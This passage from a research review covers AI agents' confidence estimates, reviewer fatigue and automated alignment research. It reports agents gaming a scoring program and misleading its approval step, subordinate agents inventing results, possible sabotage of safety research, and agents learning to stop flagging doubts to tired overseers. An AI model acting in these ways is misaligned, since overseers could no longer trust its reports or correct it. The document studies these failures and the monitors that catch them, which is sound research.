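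In an experiment, researchers know the right answers, so they can measure separately whether a confidence score changes people's trust and whether it improves their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. After 20 practice rounds, each worker made 40 predictions. For each one, they gave their own answer first, then chose between it and a prediction program's answer. Half also saw the program's confidence, shown as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

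When shown the program's confidence score, people switched to its answer much more often if its confidence was above 80%. Without the score, they switched about equally often regardless of its confidence. People alone were right 65% of the time and the program 75%, and showing the score made no significant difference to the accuracy of people's final answers.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the cases in which the program had low confidence were also hard for people, who did worse than the program at every level of confidence. Falling back on their own judgement when the program was unsure therefore didn't help. The experiment had only nine people in each combination of conditions, so it could also have missed a small improvement.

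A flag is most useful when the reviewer can find out something the agent couldn't, for instance by repeating a measurement on another instrument. A reviewer who only rereads the agent's argument may get stuck at the same point.

Later experiments confirm that people notice stated confidence, but the size of the effect varies. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI, and its confidence was a poor predictor of whether they adopted its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question raised appropriate switching by 12%. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which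 people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. A team could therefore display an agent's record on similar tasks next to its confidence score.

People can also trust an AI too little. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done much better by accepting every answer. Seeing an explanation then made them more confident, but their accuracy barely changed, at 48.8%.

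### Learning to correct a score

Reviewers can learn to correct a score that is consistently too high. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a cloud of moving dots, an AI's claim about which colour was more common, and the AI's confidence in that claim. The participants judged whether the claim was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were equally common, so the confidence score was their only clue. The AI was right half the time.

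| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted up or down | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

After 50 rounds, people did as well with an overconfident AI as with one whose scores had no such bias. At first they accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end. People had more trouble with the reversed scores, and 44% of those who saw them never learned to use them.

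Research reviewers have a much harder job than the participants in this experiment. The experiment's scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, whereas software agents' estimates often had an AUROC close to 0.6. The participants also learned within seconds whether an answer was right, while a research team may wait weeks to find out. Relabelling the scores would spare each reviewer from learning the correction alone.

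An overconfident agent may also affect how reviewers judge their own work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after they stopped using it, and immediate feedback removed only part of the effect.

### How people read hedges

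Agents often express doubt in words, such as "this should fix the problem". In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how 301 participants interpreted such language. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all much older than today's agents.

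When the models explained their answers in their usual way, readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities on the same questions. The token probabilities thus contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but readers got little of it from the explanations.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to say they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' estimates closely followed the stated confidence. They also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Agents that write long reports may therefore gain unearned trust, and a team would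 do better to require a short statement of confidence at the top.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. But matching the wording did not improve people's accuracy when they also had to answer the questions themselves. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, so when a hedge made them doubt an answer, they had little basis for choosing a better one.

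*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study in which hedges lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without making them more accurate.

### When a person improves on the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

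Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
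|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a task well are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, scarce experts would gain more from flags than a larger number of less qualified reviewers would.

The overall loss is less certain than the effect of relative skill. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. But in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a loss of 0.35 standard deviations in newer experiments with generative AI. Combinations in which people and the AI handled different parts of a task did better. AI agents carried out the *AutoAnalysis* review, and the three researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

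A lack of feedback may explain some of the poor results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies from the 2024 review. Among studies where the AI explained its answers, combined results were 0.60 standard deviations better in those that told participants how their decisions had turned out. The confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.94, and because the comparison is between studies, other differences between them could be responsible.

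These averages don't show that a research team would do better without reviewers. In most of the experiments, the person and the AI answered the same question from much the same information, and accepting every AI answer gave good results. Accepting every result is a poor option if only 35% of an agent's results are right, and a research reviewer can run a test instead of offering a second opinion. The averages do give a reason for caution when the agent is already more reliable than its reviewer.

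### Agents that wear down their overseers

Reviewers' skills may decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent asks for approval many times and produces more text than a person can follow, so the person begins to approve out of habit. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep the person's skills and knowledge of the project up to date. The person is then poorly prepared to notice when the agent makes a rare and serious mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

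Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat a tired reviewer's approval as success, agents learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and reviewers then look even less closely. Rewarding accepted results can teach agents to stop flagging, especially if reviewers also become easier to satisfy.

The paper is a position paper with no new experiment, and part of its evidence is people's descriptions of their own fatigue. A study by Balepur and colleagues, summarised in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), comes closer to a test. Coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code, and most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent. This supports the claim about lost understanding, but it doesn't show that people became worse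 at finding errors.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts over many steps as the user tries to keep up. They doubt that better explanations and logs would be enough, because reading them takes attention that reviewers are short of.

They propose changes to the software and to the way teams organise reviews. Several would apply directly to flags and confidence scores:

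- Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor them.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all its changes together, instead of asking for approval at each step.
- The team plants known errors, called canaries, in the agent's output and counts how many the reviewers catch.
- Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do some of the work without AI.
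- People who approve results do not benefit from their approval, and the team does not reward them for volume.

A team could estimate the catch rates in the example at the start of this section by planting errors. Suppose it plants 20 errors among unflagged results and the reviewers find four. The estimated catch rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 44%. If the reviewers used to catch half, that is enough evidence that they have relaxed. Random checks measure how often the agent is wrong, but measuring how often reviewers miss errors requires errors the team already knows about.

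The remedies have drawbacks. Recording a view first makes each review take longer, which narrows the review band. Zhang's participants committed to an answer first, and the program's confidence scores still didn't make their decisions more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike tools that make them think harder, and that measuring how long reviewers take is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse.

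### What scientists want to check themselves

Some scientists want to know more than whether a result is right. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, reports on interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2 groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

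Several of the scientists check AI-generated answers against the original publications. They worry about subtle errors in confident answers and about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 adds that researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and which files it opened.

A confidence score would give reviewers only part of what they want. A calibrated 90% would help a scientist decide whether to check a number in a table. It wouldn't show that the agent had ignored a contradictory paper or read confidential patient records, either of which could make a correct number unusable. The agent could state a separate probability that it had missed no important study, but a list of the searches it ran would be easier to check. A system log is better evidence of which files the agent accessed than any estimate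 from the agent.

Some of the scientists' reasons for doing the work themselves are unrelated to reliability. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach students, and another doubted that a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing. A better confidence score would not change either view. But 17 interviews, with people recruited through an earlier survey, can't show how common these views are.

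### Reviewing afterwards or guiding along the way

Some researchers argue that a person should steer the work while it is under way instead of judging a finished result. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed research agenda for AI safety, argues that reviewing afterwards works best when the goal is clear, as in a software repair. In exploratory research, no test shows whether the agent is off course, and one early mistake can invalidate all the work that builds on it. The more the work has branched, the harder it is to trace a fault to the decision that caused it. A reviewer at the end may also never learn which promising paths the agent didn't try.

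Unger and Narayanan make a related argument about agents in general. They say a person who delegates a task and returns only to verify it takes no part in the work itself. They want agents to show their sources, assumptions and uncertainties as they work, and to respond quickly enough for a person to keep steering. Such an agent could tell the researcher that it doubts an assumption before hours of work depend on it.

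Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance, planned together with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers in this study reported taking the shortcut of assuming that an agent would do what its plan said. Approving a plan early takes little effort, but someone still has to check whether the agent followed it.

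Guiding agents draws on the same limited attention as reviewing their work. The research agenda acknowledges that researchers already struggle to manage a handful of agents and fail to notice when one cheats. Unger and Narayanan report that many programmers who supervise coding agents complain of overload and burnout, though they expect faster agents to help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated websites. Supervision made manipulative designs less likely to succeed in 14 of 16 tasks, but the supervisors had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

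At OpenAI, one researcher's agents did more than 45 hours of work a day in October. If they needed ten minutes of guidance for every two hours of work, guiding them would take nearly four hours of the researcher's day, before any review of the results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the time and mental load of oversight along with the errors it catches. It also notes that existing demonstrations of agents that consult a researcher don't establish when an agent should interrupt, especially if one person supervises many.

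Whether guidance saves time overall depends on how much it improves the results. Suppose 35% of an agent's results are right and a team spends two hours reviewing each one, or 5.7 hours per confirmed result. Ten minutes of guidance per task would make up for the time spent if it raised the success rate to 38%, while an hour would have to raise it to about 53%. A short conversation about the goal and the choice of data could plausibly achieve the smaller gain, since agents did much better when they received such information early. Continuous supervision would have to raise the success rate far more, and the software tests showed that a drop in the agent's confidence is a poor indicator of when to check on it.

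## What has been measured on the output of human–agent teams

Researchers could test whether better confidence estimates raise a team's useful output by giving two groups of research teams the same agents and changing only the estimates. One group would see accurate estimates, and the other would see uninformative ones or none. The researchers would then count the correct and relevant results each group produced per hour of human time. Both groups need the same agents because a newer model may produce better work as well as better estimates, making it unclear which of the two helped.

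Suppose that in such a trial 35% of the agents' results are right and reviewers without scores pick results at random. If the other reviewers have scores with an AUROC of 0.62, about half of the results they pick would be right. Each group would have to review about 170 results for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At two hours a review, the two groups would need about 680 hours of expert time.

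Researchers have measured parts of the question in less demanding studies. The Erdős study counted useful answers but not the hours spent on them, laboratory experiments on displayed confidence used short questions, and tests with simulated users recorded no human time. Studies of text labelling show how much human effort a model's uncertainty estimates can save, though labelling is much simpler than research. Studies of research teams are more realistic, but they didn't vary the agents' confidence.

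### Letting a model's doubt choose what people label

Social scientists often want to know what share of a large set of texts has some property, such as being polite. People label texts well but slowly, while a language model can label all of them in minutes with some mistakes. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) combines the two and uses the model's confidence to choose which texts people should label. In tests on politeness, stance (which side a text takes on an issue) and bias, the method cut the number of human labels needed by more than 25% in each case.

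People who label mostly doubtful texts see an unrepresentative sample, so the calculation has to correct for the way the team chose it. Let fᵢ be the model's label for text i (1 for polite, 0 for not), yᵢ the label a person would give, and πᵢ the probability that the team sends the text to a person. Let ξᵢ be 1 if the team does send it and 0 if it doesn't. The standard estimate of the share of polite texts, in what statisticians call active inference, is

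(1/n) Σ [fᵢ + (ξᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − fᵢ)].

The first term is the model's label. The second corrects it when a person has checked the text and disagreed. If a text had only a 10% chance of selection, its correction counts ten times, because it stands in for similar texts that nobody checked. On average ξᵢ/πᵢ equals 1, so the two terms together average fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ), which is yᵢ. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the model labels badly or its confidence is meaningless, as long as every text has some chance of selection.

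Poor confidence makes the estimate less precise. The selection adds a variance of

(1/n²) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² (1/πᵢ − 1),

and only the texts that the model labelled wrongly contribute to it. The team should therefore give those texts a high chance of selection. For yes-or-no labels, the best choice is to make πᵢ proportional to the square root of the model's chance of being wrong.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 texts, mislabels 2% of the 500 easy ones and 30% of the 500 hard ones, and people have time to label 200. The best split gives each easy text about an 8% chance of being labeled by a person and each hard text about a 32% chance. The table shows the margin of error for the share of polite texts, assuming that about half are polite.

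| How the team uses 200 human labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Random texts, ignoring the model's labels | ±6.2 points |
| Random texts, correcting the model's labels | ±5.0 points |
| Mostly texts the model is unsure of | ±4.1 points |
| Mostly texts the model is sure of, because its confidence is reversed | ±8.2 points |

With random selection, people would have to label about 270 texts to get a margin of 4.1 points, so using the model's uncertainty to choose texts saves a little over a quarter of the work. Reversing the model's confidence doubles the margin, which is worse than ignoring the model altogether. Gligorić and colleagues built in safeguards against this that guarantee the result is no less accurate than one based on human labels alone.

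A research team could use the same correction to estimate how many of its agents' results are wrong. Suppose an agent is unsure of 40 results and confident in 60, and the team reviews each doubtful result with a probability of 50% and each confident one with a probability of 10%. It finds 10 errors in the 20 doubtful results it reviews and 1 in the 6 confident ones. The error rate among the reviewed results is 11/26, or 42%. Dividing the errors in each group by that group's probability of review gives an estimate of 10/0.5 + 1/0.1 = 30 errors in all 100 results. This estimate is very rough, because a third of it comes from the single error among the confident results, but it isn't biased by the team reviewing doubtful results more often.

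The method improves the estimate of an average, but a team that wants to build on a result needs to know whether that particular result is right. It also treats the human label as the truth. That is reasonable for politeness, which a person can judge by reading a few sentences, but expert referees sometimes disagree about a proof after days of work. The 25% saving is therefore good evidence that a model's uncertainty can direct human effort, but weak evidence of how much time it would save in research.

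### Fewer questions for the same work

In the purchasing experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents chose the right supplier in all 640 cases, but the number of questions the person had to answer depended on the agents' policy. When the person was rarely free and searching was expensive, agents that decided alone asked four questions for every four purchases. Agents under the coordinated policy asked three and made 3.6 searches to find the rest of the information themselves. In simulations with 48 tasks, coordination saved the person about five answers per set.

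The person in that experiment was a script, and every agent could tell whether it had found the information it needed, which research agents often can't do. The policy also varied only the decision about when to ask, and the agents' estimates stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues varied the estimates in a separate simulation, and the errors raised their policy's average cost by less than one percent. But when the policy underestimated how often the person was free, the simpler policy, in which agents decide alone, did slightly better.

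In Shaikh's simulation of handovers, by contrast, misleading signals lowered the agent's accuracy by almost ten points. The difference is roughly between calibration and discrimination. Wang and colleagues changed the size of the probabilities, which often leaves the best action the same, while Shaikh hid some failures so that the agent could no longer tell them from successes. Both studies are simulations, but they suggest that a team would gain more from agents that notice their failures than from agents that state accurate probabilities.

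### Agents and attention at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is the internal study that Wang and colleagues cite for employees' triage tools. By August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. As agents spread through Anthropic, the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. The researchers also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

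The same study, which draws on internal data and 17 employee interviews, identifies human attention as the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half of their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, one engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring the agents' pipelines.

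A measure of useful output has to account for time spent on meta-work, such as building and fixing tools. Suppose reading everything would take an employee 20 hours a week and a triage tool lets them safely skip a quarter of it. The tool saves five hours of reading, but if they spend three hours a week building and fixing it, the net gain is two. Confidence scores from the agents themselves might take less of the employee's time, but somebody would still have to check that the scores were good enough to act on.

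The output figures don't measure how much of the work was useful. NDTV reports that engineers made about five times as many commits (saved changes to code) as six months earlier, and that the researchers caution that more code isn't necessarily better code. If each commit takes as long to review as before, total review time has also grown fivefold, unless people review less of the code. The commit count doesn't show which happened. Better models may also have increased output, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any change in the agents' confidence.

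Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise and implementation skill. Those priorities may not suit reviewing AI work, because Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments suggest that people improve on an AI's work mainly when they are better at the task than the AI. But the technical part of a review may be the easiest to automate, which may leave people to judge which results matter.

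### The rejected papers and the agents' own reviews

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of the experiment with the unpublished NeurIPS papers, including whether the agents knew that their work was weak. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had $3,000 to spend on the model as well as computing time for experiments. One had to study how far the personas that language models adopt can be described and controlled. The other had to design a detector that warns when new data differ from the data behind a model that makes predictions from tables.

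Each agent could send its draft to a second agent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. In fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer was right never to recommend acceptance, but it was too lenient. Its usual verdict was "Weak Reject", while the experts, who had spent months on the same questions, gave a "Reject" and a "Strong Reject". By the original deadline, both agents had also told the organisers that their own reviews stood at "Weak Reject" and had listed what they would do with more time.

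The last of these reviews also contained most of the experts' main criticisms.

| Experts' criticism | The agent's own final review |
|---|---|
| *Paper on personas* | |
| The traits studied look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| The measure may be circular | It is unclear how a fixed word list can separate wordiness from topic |
| The training data are small and poorly justified | Training on a harmless tone and finding no harmful actions is almost true by definition |
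| Heavy hedging hides what the agent did | One hedged passage of 40 lines argues with imaginary reviewers |
| *Paper on the detector* | |
| A few failed tests can't support so broad a conclusion | Six failed statistics of the agent's own design don't show that nothing works |
| The paper makes no original positive contribution | The work largely confirms what researchers already believed |
| The validation is insufficient | The comparisons rest on the agent's own versions of rival methods, not the published code |

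The reviews mixed these points with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers accurately reflected how little the agents had found. They also cited the most lenient outside review, so a reader would have seen both a warning and a recommendation, with no indication of which to believe.

An overall verdict from each agent would still have been useful. If a laboratory had asked its experts to read only papers that passed the agents' own reviews, the experts would have read neither paper and saved days of work. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer recognises bad papers or rejects everything. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about their reviewer, and cite their earlier tests on standard benchmarks, in which leading models were poor at telling their own successes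 from their failures even as their accuracy improved.

The rule about when to stop mattered as much as the estimates. The experiment required a paper and gave the agents no way to abstain, which Kirgis and colleagues say may have led one agent to write up a negative result. That agent had tried six approaches to the detector and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after tests on small or artificial datasets, with about 110 hours left. If it had sent a researcher a two-line question asking whether the tests justified giving up, the researcher could probably have seen the mistake that the expert later called a "huge leap". Answering would have taken minutes, far less time than grading the finished paper.

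Some of the agents' output was useful. Both experts were impressed by the literature reviews, and each noted minor findings of interest. One was that training a model only on the style of harmful answers, without the harmful content, didn't make it misbehave more broadly. The agents also did all the engineering without help. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent noticed and corrected it. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subordinates, so these cases support checking during the work, but they provide little evidence about stated confidence, which played no part.

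People were not well calibrated about the agents either. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their co-authors, whose median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would get at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. Half thought the agents would review their own work productively. A team that relies on its own estimates instead of its agents' may therefore misjudge where the weak points are.

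The result calls for caution, partly because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the project's five leads, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate over whether AI will soon improve itself explosively, and that this could influence their research. The agents' own reviewer, which had no stake in the debate, rejected the papers too, so this bias probably doesn't explain the harsh verdicts. A rerun of the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in a weak paper and negative self-reviews. But three main runs on two questions are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

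The method also takes a lot of work, which is why so few people have measured research output directly. Kapoor and Narayanan report that, besides the experts' grading, the team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. At that rate, a trial of confidence reports with dozens of papers in each group would take thousands of hours.

### Research that a benchmark can check

Agents on the same model did much better when a program could score their work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an August study in which researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, flattery of the user, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's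 safety training).

Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 60% of one gap and none of another scored zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

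For all ten behaviours, the best method on the agents' leaderboard also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial conversations.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method for the same benchmarks. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven behaviours for which people proposed ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

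The comparison favours the agents in two ways. People had to submit their idea without testing it, while the agents could improve theirs after each score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would still be more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The hidden benchmark and the audit guard against mistaking this luck for progress. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

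People could benefit from these agents' work without the agents' confidence being accurate. The agents produced 1,601 methods, which would have taken a person most of a working year to read at an hour each. The scoring program narrowed these to ten for the researchers to examine closely. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and a monitoring program compared the description with the code. The system froze the paper before any results came in, so the agent couldn't change its reasons afterwards. Readers didn't get a probability from the agent, but they could follow the method and repeat the result.

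Guidance from people didn't help either. In a study by Chen and colleagues, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea scored about the same as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. By contrast, agents given vague office tasks or incomplete software requests did much better when they received the missing information early. The benchmark in Chen's study probably explains the difference. It already defined success for the safety agents and corrected them every half hour, and a request for help adds little when a quick test can answer the question.

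People spent their time mainly on building and validating the benchmarks. The researchers found that improving results on a single benchmark didn't produce a method that worked elsewhere, so each behaviour needed several. They don't report how many hours the benchmark work took, so nobody can calculate the study's useful output per hour of human time. A benchmark only has to be built once, though, and can then be used for many attempts.

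A language model that monitored the runs flagged 39 of the 1,601 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of them the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten it had built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the program that approved methods. Some runs involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. The monitor may have missed other cases, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

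One of the ten behaviours was answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance. The agents found training methods that reduced this behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model, including on the hidden benchmark. Agents may therefore help make other models more honest about doubt. The benchmarks can't show whether such a model would also report doubt at the end of a week-long experiment.

### Does safety research gain more than capability research?

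Some people hope that calibrated agents would help safety research in particular, because its results are harder to check automatically. If reviewers are a tighter bottleneck there, saving their time speeds up safety research more than research that makes models more capable. Suppose checking takes 60% of a safety project's hours and 20% of a capability project's. If good confidence reports halved checking time, the safety project would run 1.43 times as fast and the capability project 1.11 times as fast.

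Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect such a gap. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour. Some harmful behaviour may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many long runs to see it reliably. Five agents running three-day tests would finish 50 in a month, a third as many as they ran in two days with the short tests. The researchers expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. They suggest training a model to predict which methods will work, so that the long tests go to the best candidates. The model would need to rank ideas well, and a good ranking matters more when a team can run fewer tests.

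*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes what could go wrong if people can't check the work. It distinguishes three ways for automated safety research to fail. The agents might sabotage it, the agents and people together might find no solution, or the results might look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices. In the second case the developers know they have failed, but in the third they go ahead, wrongly confident that the next model is safe. An agent that honestly reported "I found no method I would stand behind" would turn some failures of the third kind into failures of the second. In safety research, that matters more than the hours such a report saves.

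The opposing argument is that developers train and test calibration on results they know to be right or wrong, and the parts of safety research that are hardest to check produce the fewest of these. Suppose half of 100 safety results are right, and reviewers accept those 50 along with 20 of the wrong ones. An agent that learned from the reviewers' verdicts would state 70% confidence on average and look perfectly calibrated, but only 50% of its results would be right. Bowkis and colleagues worry about systematic errors that both people and agents miss, which are likely to be among those 20.

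Better confidence reports can't help reviewers catch errors they wouldn't recognise. In the two-hour example, the review band disappears if reviewers catch fewer than a quarter of the wrong results. At that point, the team would have to improve its tests or its reviewers before flags could help.

The advantage for safety research could then disappear. Suppose confidence reports still halve checking time in the capability project, where agents have a long record of scored results, but cut it by only a tenth in the safety project. The capability project would again run 1.11 times as fast, and the safety project 1.06 times.

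The two fields are also less sharply divided than the argument assumes. The ten behaviours that Chen and colleagues studied belong to safety research, yet a program could score them. Kirgis and colleagues' detector task was not specific to safety, and the agents still failed at it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress on tasks with a clear test, such as making models run more efficiently, and slower progress on open-ended questions. How quickly a team can learn whether a result is right probably matters more than the field it belongs to.

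Chen and colleagues took one step towards the harder kind of problem. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, to simulate a future in which today's model has to align its successor. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only the ten known behaviours, so it couldn't detect a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

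For those faults, Chen and colleagues propose a forecaster that predicts from one generation of models which rare failures will appear in the next. Developers could score its predictions once the next generation arrived, which would give safety research some of the known outcomes that calibration needs. The record would grow slowly, because each generation adds only one round of outcomes, and developers would score a failure that nobody recognised as one that hadn't happened.
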